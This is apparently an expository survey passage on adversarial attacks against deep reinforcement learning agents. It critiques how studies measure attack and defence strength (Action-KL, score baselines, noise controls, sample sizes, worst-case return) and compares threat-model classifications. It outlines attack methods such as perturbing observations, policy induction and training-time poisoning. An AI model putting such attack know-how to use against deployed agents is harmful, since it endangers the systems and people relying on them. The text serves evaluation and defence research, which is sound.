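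Kos and Song also mapped the actions their A3C agent chose around a single frame, altering the image step by step along the FGSM direction and along a random one. Small steps often led to a different action, even after they merged duplicate actions. Duplicates therefore inflate the count of changed actions but don't fully explain the agent's sensitivity, at least for this frame. Because an A3C agent's policy is stochastic, Kos and Song drew the action seven times at each point and kept the most common one. A tester who draws only once will count changes that the attack didn't cause. If an agent gives one action a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, two draws from the same screen will differ 42% of the time.

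Comparing the probabilities avoids drawing actions at all. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, do this in their attack on DreamerV3, a world-model agent. Their attacker records perturbations that lower the agent's own value estimate, finds the 32 directions that best summarise them among 12,288 pixel values, and searches only those directions during the game. Their measure of behavioural change, Action-KL, is the average over the attacked steps of

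KL(p ‖ q) = Σₐ p(a) · log(p(a)/q(a))

where p holds the action probabilities for the true image and q those for the altered one. It is zero when the two match and grows as they move apart.

Action-KL can be large even when the agent's most probable action stays the same. If the probabilities of two actions go from 0.99 and 0.01 to 0.60 and 0.40, the divergence is 0.46, although the first action is still more probable. If they go from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the most probable action changes, but the divergence is only 0.0008. Moving probability from one "up" action to a duplicate "up" action also raises the divergence without changing how the paddle moves. Adding up the probabilities of equivalent actions first would prevent this.

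In Wang and colleagues' own results, Action-KL follows the damage only loosely. They tested six attacks on a simulated walking robot and on Crafter, a survival game. UAP-RL is Tekgul and colleagues' universal mask, and DAPGD is a gradient attack that pushes the two sets of probabilities apart using a different measure of distance.

| Attack | Walker: Action-KL | Walker: fall in return | Crafter: Action-KL | Crafter: fall in return |
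|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAD | 0.753 | 1.8% | 1.837 | 19.8% |
| UAP-RL | 1.000 | 23.3% | 0.310 | 29.7% |
| PA-AD | 1.35 | 17.4% | 0.913 | 19.8% |
| Illusory | 1.018 | 16.5% | 1.562 | 19.8% |
| DAPGD | 0.775 | 18.8% | 1.960 | 9.9% |
| CIVA | 1.130 | 26.1% | 0.326 | 29.7% |

In Crafter, damage was greatest for the two attacks that changed the action probabilities least and smallest for the attack that changed them most. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a larger divergence doesn't mean a stronger attack, although they mark a higher Action-KL as better for the attacker in their tables.

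The MAD row also looks suspicious. MAD searches for the perturbation that maximises this divergence, yet it had the lowest Action-KL of all on the walker. In Wang and colleagues' pseudocode, the search starts from the unaltered image, where the divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is therefore zero, apart from rounding errors or randomness in the network. Their pseudocode for DAPGD has the same flaw, which starting from a random point would avoid. If their code matches the pseudocode, CIVA beat two baselines that were weakened by their starting point.

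### The zero point of a percentage

Wang and colleagues report that CIVA cut the agent's Pong score by 85.71%, from 21 to 3. They divide the 18-point fall by the unattacked score of 21, but Pong scores run from −21 to 21, so the fall is 43% of the range. Their formula would count a tie as a 100% drop and a complete defeat as a 200% drop. With a score of 3, the agent was still ahead of its opponent. Wang and colleagues also write that its cumulative reward levelled off near 3 once the attack began, so the attack seems to have stopped the agent from gaining points without making it lose them.

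On the walker, the same formula understates the attack because it covers the whole episode, while the attack starts at step 200 of 1,000. If the unattacked robot earns its 952 points at an even rate, it earns about 762 of them after the attack starts. The loss of 248 points is then 33% of what the attacker could have taken away, compared with the 26% in the table.

A better scale runs from the score of an agent that acts at random to the score of the unattacked agent:

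(R_natural − R_attacked) / (R_natural − R_random)

In Pong a random agent loses nearly every point, so this gives about 43% again. In a game where a random agent scores 400 and the victim normally scores 1,000, an attack that cuts the victim's score to 400 removes its whole advantage over random play, but the raw formula gives a drop of only 60%. A result above 100% on the scale adjusted for random play means the agent is doing worse than it would by acting at random. The Ant robot that walked the wrong way under the learned attacker of 2021 is probably an example.

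### Noise of equal size

A fall in return is evidence that the direction of an attack's perturbation matters only if random noise of the same size causes a smaller fall. Kos and Song tested this on their Pong agent by adding a random amount between 0 and β to each pixel. The agent's play hardly suffered with β up to 0.02 but suffered severely from 0.05 upwards. FGSM was damaging at much lower levels, and their plots for it use ε = 0.001 and 0.005. Noise with β = 0.02 can change a pixel four times as much as FGSM with ε = 0.005, so the damage at 0.005 must come from the direction of the change.

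At ε = 0.05 or more, the same result would prove little about this agent, because an attacker who can change every pixel that much doesn't need a gradient. Matching the average change made by FGSM takes β = 2ε, because FGSM shifts nearly every pixel by the full ε, while this noise shifts a pixel by β/2 on average. The noise also only brightens the image, so noise between −ε and ε would be closer to the changes the attacker is allowed to make.

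Wang and colleagues set ε to 24/255 (about 0.094), nearly twice the level at which noise ruined Kos and Song's agent. They chose it because much smaller values barely hurt the victim, but they didn't test plain noise. Their other results partly make up for this. In Pong, DAPGD and the universal mask had the same limit and left the agent with 19 and 18 points, so large changes alone don't seem to do much to this agent. On the walker, searching 32 random directions instead of the 32 chosen ones cut the return by only 6.9%. A noise run would have taken little compute and shown how much damage plain noise does in all three tasks.

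### Few trials and few victims

Lin and colleagues tested the enchanting attack from ten starting points at each horizon but don't say how many trials they ran from each. If they ran one, a 70% success rate would be 7 successes out of 10, with a 95% confidence interval of about 35% to 93%. They report "more than 70%", which would then require at least 8 successes, and 8 would give an interval of about 44% to 97%. With ten trials from each starting point, a 70% rate would have an interval of roughly 60% to 79%, which would be too narrow if trials from the same point tend to succeed or fail together. With only one trial from each, 7 successes against one agent and 4 against another would be weak evidence that the second agent is more robust.

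Wang and colleagues ran five episodes per attack on a single trained agent for each task, and they report no measure of spread. All six of their average Pong scores under attack are whole numbers. The average of five whole-number scores is a whole number only about one time in five, so the chance of getting six in a row is roughly 1 in 15,000. All seven of their Crafter scores, including the unattacked one, end in .10. Perhaps the five episodes were identical, or the figures come from single episodes. Either way, the real sample may be smaller than five. On the walker, the agent scored 704 under CIVA and 731 under the universal mask, but these figures aren't enough to tell which attack is stronger.

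The number of episodes needed depends on how much the return varies. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) reports one defended Walker2d agent whose returns under attack had a standard deviation of about 2,100. The standard error of that agent's average return is about 940 points over 5 episodes, 470 over 20, and 66 over the 1,000 episodes used in the paper.

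The interquartile mean summarises a set of episodes by averaging the middle half of the scores and discarding the top and bottom quarters. This steadies the estimate but can hide the rare failures a safety test is meant to find. An attack that makes a robot fall in one episode out of five could leave the interquartile mean unchanged, because the falls would be in the discarded bottom quarter.

Papers also differ in what they mean by "seed." Wang and colleagues used five seeds to run five episodes of the same agent. Training seeds produce different agents, like the 21 that Zhang and colleagues trained for each setting in 2021. Running one agent for a thousand episodes measures that agent precisely but gives very little information about its training method.

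### Attack rates, the attacker's reward and learning curves

An attack rate can be misleading when the attack shortens the episode. If a Hopper robot falls at step 100 after ten attacks, the rate is 10%, although ten attacks would be only 1% of a normal 1,000-step episode. Reporting the number of attacks as well as the rate avoids the problem.

For a substitute objective, the natural measure is the attacker's reward minus what the victim would earn of that reward without an attack. The unattacked runs of Tretschk and colleagues make this subtraction possible. Without such runs, a tester could credit the attack with points the victim would have scored anyway.

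A learning curve recorded under attack reflects both the attacker's control over the agent and the attack's effect on what the agent learns, and only a test with the attack switched off separates them. Curves for defences are also ambiguous when the agent and its adversary train together, because a rising curve may mean that the agent has become more robust or that the adversary has become worse. *UACER* (2025) describes a way to tell which. It tests the defended agent's robustness every five rounds of training, but the final score comes from a new adversary trained against the frozen agent.

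### Weak victims look robust

In *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, Dabholkar, Hare and colleagues (2023) trained agents to direct a simulated army in the strategy game StarCraft II, then attacked the agents with FGSM and recorded 100 episodes at each perturbation size. Most agents lost much of their median reward at ε = 0.05 or 0.08. One A3C agent, which had to cross a dry riverbed and attack the enemy, lost far less, even at ε above 0.1, but it had also earned much less than the PPO agent without perturbation.

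To find out whether the A3C agent resisted the attack because of its training algorithm or because it played poorly, they trained another PPO agent for only 1 million time steps instead of about 40 million, so that it earned about as much as the A3C agent. This PPO agent resisted the attack about as well as the A3C agent. They then sampled 10,000 random points within ε = 0.1 of one observation. Each weak agent made almost the same prediction at nearly all of them.

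Random points are a poor test of the worst case, though. These observations have more than 65,000 values, and random noise in so many dimensions rarely hits a harmful direction, as Szegedy and colleagues had already seen with handwritten digits. A stronger attack than FGSM might still have changed these agents' behavior. Either way, an agent that does the same thing whatever it observes is useless, yet it will pass any test that attacks its observations.

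Lin and colleagues suggest the opposite, that stronger agents may be more robust. In most of their games, DQN agents were more vulnerable than A3C agents, which generally play better. Their comparison varied the algorithm as well as the quality of play. Dabholkar and colleagues varied only the amount of training, which makes for a cleaner comparison, but they tested only one scenario and one fast attack.

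A defence should be judged by the return that remains under attack as well as the share lost, because weak agents have little return to lose. In HalfCheetah tests by Andam and colleagues, the return of an agent trained with a defence called Radial fell from 4,054 without an attack to 4,028 under the worst attack, a loss of less than 1%. With their own method, Advis, the return fell by 14%, from 4,781 to 4,111, but remained higher than Radial's.

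### Average and worst-case return

An attacker doesn't pick attacks at random, so the average success rate over many attacks doesn't describe a realistic situation. In *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026), several agents had to find their way across a small grid. Three training runs of the same method had nearly identical average success rates under attack (94.6%, 95.1% and 94.6%), but in the worst test condition their rates were much lower and further apart (72.5%, 75.8% and 84.2%).

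Andam and colleagues found the same problem when they ranked five agents against 432 versions of PA-AD, each with different training settings. The top agent by mean or median return was one that some attackers had ruined. Ranking by lowest return put an agent that no attacker had ruined in first place, as did ranking by conditional value at risk (CVaR), which averages the return over the worst few per cent of attackers. They train 2,328 attackers against each agent in total, so a 1% CVaR covers about 23 attackers.

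CVaR depends less on a single lucky attacker than the minimum does, but it depends on the other attackers in the set. If a tester adds 2,000 useless attackers, the worst 1% of results will include more from mediocre attackers and the agent will look more robust, whereas the minimum won't rise. The percentage chosen can also change which defence scores better. On Walker2d, Advis did better than a defence called SA-Reg when the average covered the worst 2% of results or less, and SA-Reg did better when it covered more.

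Reporting the agent's lowest success rate across several attacks tends to understate its robustness when each attack is run for only a few episodes. Suppose five attacks each leave the agent with a true success rate of 80%, and the tester runs 30 episodes of each. The lowest of the five measured rates will average about 71% by chance alone. The tester can avoid this bias by choosing the strongest attack on one set of episodes and reporting the agent's success rate against it on a new set.

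### How many attackers a defence should face

Learned attackers have hyperparameters, such as the learning rate, and a badly tuned attacker makes any defence look good. Andam and colleagues trained six defended agents and ran the same 432 PA-AD configurations against each. The strongest 5% of configurations, about 22 per agent, overlapped little between agents, so an attacker tuned on one defence is likely to be a poor test of another.

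For every agent, they therefore trained 1,296 PA-AD attackers, 600 attackers of the learned type from 2021 and 432 robust Sarsa attackers, compared with 30, 50 or 216 attackers in earlier work. They also tried smaller random searches for robust Sarsa, with 7, 14, 28 and 56 settings. None beat the full grid, though the larger ones came closer.

Thorough testing takes a lot of processor time. In a second paper, *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) put it at 1,382 hours for one method on one robot, or about 58 days on a single core. Of the agents that reached the full test, they report the one that did best under attack. Because they use the same attackers to choose the agent and to score it, every defence in their tables looks somewhat better than it is.

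The two papers together show how much a defence's apparent success depends on the defences it is compared with. In the first paper, Advis had the best worst-case return on all three robots, while WocaR-RL had a worst case of −88.8 on HalfCheetah. But Andam and colleagues had removed a penalty that is part of the original WocaR-RL, in order to test each idea separately. When they added such a penalty in the second paper, WocaR-RL's worst case rose to 4,397 on HalfCheetah and from 185 to 4,444 on Walker2d, compared with 4,111 and 2,155 for Advis. Advis remained ahead only on Hopper.

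### Test practice in 2025 and 2026

The amount of testing varies enormously between papers that use similar language about robustness.

| Source | Trained agents | Episodes | Attackers per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* | Median of 8 | 20 | About 70 training runs, lowest score kept |
| *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* | 3 | 30 per restart | Lowest of 5 restarts of PGD, as an extra check |
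| Wang and colleagues | 1 per task | 5 | 6 attacks |
| Andam and colleagues, both papers | 3 | 1,000 per attacker | 2,328 learned attackers |

*Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) gives every defence the same number of attacker training runs, so that none looks more robust because of a less thorough search for attacks. He et al. repeated their attack on defended agents with ten random seeds.

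Several groups have published benchmarks to make such tests easier to compare. *Robust Gymnasium* (2025) treats random noise as the easy level of a test and an adversarial attacker as the hard one. *RoAd-RL* (2026) runs every attack and defence over a list of perturbation sizes and seeds. Its example uses three seeds and four sizes, including zero, so each table contains the unattacked score. It also computes each episode's seed by a fixed formula, so testers can compare attacked and unattacked runs that start the same way. *RobustRLlib* (2026) covers 44 kinds of perturbation and plots the spread over three training seeds. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for world-model agents, warns that apparent robustness can depend strongly on the test protocol, based on research on defences for image classifiers.

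Three seeds are common because training is slow, but three agents give only a rough idea of how much a method's results vary. Mistakes can also spread through shared software. Andam and colleagues found an error in the search code of one defence and in all the later code built on it.

### Judging a claimed attack or defence

A reader can check a published claim in this order:

1. Find out what the attacker wanted and whether the headline number measures it. For an attack during training, look for the agent's behaviour with the attack switched off.
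2. Compare the unattacked agent's score with that of a random agent. If the two are close, the test can't support a claim about attacks or defences.
3. Replace percentages with raw scores, and place them on the scale from the random agent to the unattacked one.
4. Look for random noise under the same norm and limit, on the same number of steps. If there is none, the weakest attack at the same limit is a rough substitute.
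5. Count the trained agents first and the episodes second, and work out how far chance could have moved the result.
6. If the claim is that a new attack beats older ones, check that the older ones were stronger than noise and did about as well as in their original papers. Failing this check doesn't undo the damage that the new attack caused, only the ranking.
7. If the claim is that a defence works, check that the attackers trained against the finished agent, and that the testers tuned them separately for each defence.
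8. For a defence, read the lowest return before the average, and ask whether the testers ran the strongest attacker again on new episodes.
9. Compare the defended agent's unattacked return with that of an ordinary agent. On Hopper, Advis had the best worst case in its first test, 1,569 against 1,129 for SA-Reg, but without an attack it earned 2,600 against 3,555.

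## Classifying and reporting an attack

By 2018 researchers had published enough attacks on reinforcement learning agents to start classifying them. A classification helps system designers find the attacks their system may face and the defences that might work. Judging a single result takes more detail, because the same attack can be harmless or very damaging depending on its settings, which most classifications leave out.

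### The threat model of 2018

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In *The Faults in Our π\*s*, Behzadan and Munir argued that agents need their own threat model. Defenders of a classifier can look for poisoned data by checking for shifts in the distribution of the training data, but an agent's training data shifts anyway as it explores. An agent may also get no reward until the end of a game, as in chess, so a defender has no running accuracy score to watch. And many agents still choose some actions at random after training, which makes it hard to tell an action caused by an attack from an ordinary one.

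Behzadan and Munir took the attacker's possible goals from computer security, which sorts attacks by the property they damage:

- Confidentiality means that the agent's reward function, training method and learned policy stay secret.
- Integrity means that the agent learns and follows policies in the way its designer intended.
- Availability means that the agent can train or act when it needs to. An attacker might keep training from converging, for example.

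An attacker can reach five parts of an agent's set-up: the environment, the sensors, the reward signal, the experience memory and the actuators. Someone attacking a self-driving car could rearrange obstacles on the road or blind its cameras with lasers. If the reward depends on the distance to the destination, false GPS signals would corrupt the reward. An attacker might also break into the replay memory between training sessions. Tampering with the actuators makes the car do something other than what the agent chose, so the agent's record of its experience also becomes wrong.

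Behzadan and Munir consider the attacker's knowledge of both the agent and the environment. Knowledge of the agent separates white-box from black-box attacks. An attacker can know a lot about one and little about the other. Someone who knows the rules of Pong and sees every move the agent makes can predict the coming states and plan a series of perturbations, but may be unable to plan ahead after seeing only occasional moves. The attacker may act passively, by watching the agent to work out its policy, or actively, by manipulating it. A budget limits these actions. For example, Behzadan and Munir cap how many pixels and frames the attacker can alter.

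Their summary table sorts papers first by phase (test time or training time), then by white-box or black-box access, and finally by whether the attacker alters observations, states or rewards. It has no column for the attacker's goal or budget, although the text defines both.

### Trained, or still training?

In that table, the only white-box attack on observations during training is Kos and Song's. Behzadan and Munir's description of it doesn't fit the "during training" label. They write that the attack began once the agent had reached its baseline performance, and that Kos and Song froze their retrained agents before evaluating them under "training-time attacks". But an attack can't affect the learning of a frozen agent. Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, classify Kos and Song's attack as a test-time attack, which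 is a better label for timing experiments on an already trained agent.

Whether an agent's weights change during an attack is a better guide to the attack's phase, training or testing, than how well the agent is performing. In Behzadan and Munir's December 2017 study, the attacks began when the agents were at or near their best, but those agents were still learning, and some recovered.

The 2018 table also places Han and colleagues under attacks on rewards at test time. This is probably a slip. A trained agent chooses its actions from observations alone, so false rewards can't affect it, and the text describes reward flipping only during training. Demontis and colleagues make a similar slip when they mark Gleave and colleagues' adversarial policies as poisoning, although the victims in that study had finished training.

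### Who studied test-time attacks first

Behzadan and Munir describe their January 2017 paper as the first report on test-time weaknesses in deep reinforcement learning, and say that Huang and colleagues extended it to TRPO and A3C. Schott and colleagues accept this order and write that Huang and colleagues later supported the finding. Demontis and colleagues instead credit Lin and colleagues and a 2017 robotics paper by Mandlekar and colleagues with the first test-time attacks, and Behzadan and Munir with the first attack during training. Lin and colleagues cannot have been first, because their paper came out a month after that of Huang and colleagues.

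The rest of the disagreement depends on what counts as a test-time attack. In January, Behzadan and Munir tested perturbations on saved copies of a DQN that was still training, but they didn't measure the effect on a finished agent's return over an episode, as Huang and colleagues did. Among the five founding papers, then, Behzadan and Munir's was the first to show that adversarial examples work on a DQN, and Huang and colleagues' was the first to show that they lower a trained agent's return.

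### How later surveys divide the attacks

Demontis and colleagues classify attacks to help designers match a defence to a threat. For each attack, they record the attacker's goal and knowledge, what the attacker changes or monitors, and whether the attacker tampers with training or uses an agent of its own. They also record how the victim learns. Goal is a main category, and its entries include reaching a target state, minimising the return, teaching the victim a target policy, planting a backdoor and stealing the model. A later revision covers 86 studies and adds the goal of making the agent learn to deviate from its intended policy.

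Their tables have no column for the budget or for timing. The closest is a column for "sequential" attacks, which depend on the current or previous state, but it doesn't show at which steps an attacker acts. Read literally, that definition includes any attack that computes a perturbation from the current screen, yet the column is blank for Huang and colleagues and for Kos and Song.

Some entries for the founding papers are also misleading:

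- Lin and colleagues appear only as attackers who aim for a target state, so their strategically-timed attack is missing.
- Tretschk and colleagues appear as minimising the return, although their attacker maximises a reward of its own.
- Huang and colleagues appear as changing the environment, although they changed observations.
- Four of the five papers are in the table for systems with several agents, while Huang and colleagues are in the one for single agents. All five used Pong, in which the opponent is a simple computer player. In the revised version, Demontis and colleagues count only agents that use reinforcement learning, which would make Pong a single-agent task.

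Surveys can disagree even about the broad category of an attack, as they do with policy induction. Behzadan and Munir class it as an attack on integrity because it forces an agent to learn the wrong policy. Demontis and colleagues reserve integrity for attacks that leave the agent's behaviour on ordinary inputs intact, such as backdoors, so they class policy induction as an attack on availability. Someone searching for defences "against integrity attacks" would therefore get different lists from the two surveys.

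Schott and colleagues classify attacks first by what the attacker alters, either the agent's observations or the dynamics of its environment. They also compare the attackers' objectives and methods. They don't mention budgets or timing when they introduce this scheme, but their general formula for an attack on a neural network includes a limit on the change to one input. For terms used in attacks on neural networks in general, they refer to a 2024 report by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and to work by ETSI, a European standards body, but they build a separate classification for agents.

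*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (October 2025) sorts attacks by perturbation type and by target, which can be the state, action, reward or model. Goal, budget and timing are not main divisions. The "model" category is a useful addition because an attacker who edits a trained agent's weights doesn't fit any of the five parts listed in 2018. The survey covers work from 2021 to 2025, which excludes all five founding papers. It also claims that no systematic review of attacks on deep reinforcement learning existed, although Schott and colleagues had published one in 2024.

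An attack's result depends on its budget and timing, but there is a good reason to leave them out of these schemes. Both are settings that can vary within one paper, whereas the part of the system under attack usually stays the same. An attacker can run FGSM with any ε, at every step or at one step in ten, and a defence such as adversarial training applies in each case.

### The five founding papers side by side

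The table below gives the settings for the main attacks in the five papers. Lin and colleagues have two rows because their two attacks have different goals.

| Attack | Phase | Goal | What is changed | Per-step budget | Per-episode budget | Timing | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behzadan and Munir, policy induction | Training | Make the learner adopt a chosen policy, here a losing one | Observation | Limit ε on each perturbation | None | Every step | Learner's reward while the attack ran |
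| Huang and colleagues | Test | Lower the return | Observation, all four stacked frames | ε under the max, L2 or L1 norm, for example 0.001 | None | Every step | Average return over ten episodes |
| Lin and colleagues, strategically-timed | Test | Lower the return | Observation | Max norm, 0.007 | Cap Γ in the formula, not enforced | When the preference gap reaches β | Return at each attack rate |
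| Lin and colleagues, enchanting | Test | Bring the agent to a chosen state | Observation | Size left to Carlini and Wagner's optimiser | None, but a horizon of 1 to 120 steps | Every step up to the horizon | Share of trials that ended near the target screen |
| Kos and Song | Test | Lower the return | Observation | FGSM, ε = 0.001 | None, but about 120 frames under the value rule | Every tenth frame, or when V(s) is above 1.4 | Fall in reward |
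| Tretschk and colleagues | Test | Earn a reward the attacker chose | Observation | L2 length of 2.82, printed as ε = 0.0001 | None | Every step | Attacker's reward, against unattacked victims and agents trained for it |

Behzadan and Munir's attack is the only one in its group when the attacks are sorted by phase, but by goal it belongs with Tretschk and colleagues' attack and the enchanting attack, because all three are meant to make the agent behave in a particular way, not just score low.

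The last column lists almost as many measures as there are attacks. Behzadan and Munir complained in 2018 that the measures in use were ad hoc, and pointed to a proposal by Ogunmolu and colleagues that would combine budget and damage in one number. In that proposal, the attacker incurs a penalty for each disturbance, multiplied by a factor ζ. When ζ is very large, the attacker's best choice is to do nothing, and as ζ falls, the attacker disturbs the agent more. The robustness score is the inverse of the ζ at which the agent's performance becomes unacceptable. Behzadan and Munir describe this threshold as the smallest such ζ, but it has to be the largest, because the attacker can do at least as much damage at every lower penalty. A tester would still have to define "unacceptable", and the score wouldn't show when the attacker acted or what it changed.

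### Using the columns as a reporting form

A tester can fill in the same columns for a new attack but needs another for the attacker's access to the victim, which is a main division in the surveys. Among the founding papers, the attacks of Lin et al., Kos et al. and Tretschk et al. all needed the victim's weights. Huang et al. tested attackers with and without the weights, and the policy induction attack used a replica of the victim.

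| Field | What to write | What nobody can judge if it is blank |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Whether the agent's weights change during the attack, and whether the attack was on during the measurement | Whether the attack changed what the agent learned |
| Goal | The outcome in terms of the task | Whether the measure fits the attack |
| What is changed | The part of the system and the point of entry, such as the newest frame only | Whether a real attacker could do it |
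| Per-step budget | The number, the norm and the scale of the inputs | Whether the agent failed because of a small change or a ruined screen |
| Per-episode budget | The cap, if any, and the number of steps attacked | Whether the attack was efficient |
| Timing | The rule and its threshold | Whether the rule did better than chance |
| Measure of success | Raw scores with and without the attack | How large the effect was |
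| Access | Weights, queries or recordings, and the time needed to compute each perturbation | Which attackers the result applies to |

"None" is a valid answer in several of these fields. For example, an attacker who perturbs every step has no per-episode budget, and knowing this helps the reader interpret the result. If the field is left blank, the reader can't tell whether there was no budget or it wasn't reported.

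An attack's goal is clearest when stated in terms of the task. Demontis and colleagues describe six attacks on driving systems this way, with goals such as making the car leave its lane, sending it on a worse route and causing a traffic jam. Their comparison also shows why the form includes computing time. Four of the six were test-time attacks, and for all four it was unclear whether an attacker could compute the perturbations fast enough to harm a moving car. None of the six had been tried on a real vehicle.

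How much a missing detail matters depends on the claim. If the claim is that an agent is vulnerable, the per-step budget is essential, but leaving out the timing rule does less harm because the agent failed, whichever rule the attack used.

To judge a claim that an attack needs only a few steps, the reader needs the number of attacked steps and the per-step budget, both for the new attack and for the one it is said to beat. Sun and colleagues left out the per-step budget for their critical point attack. For a claim that an attacker taught the agent a policy, the phase field is essential.

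A report claiming that a defence works needs to fill in every field, because the defended agent has withstood only attackers with the goal, access and budgets that the testers tried. If any of these is left blank, the reader cannot tell which attackers those were.
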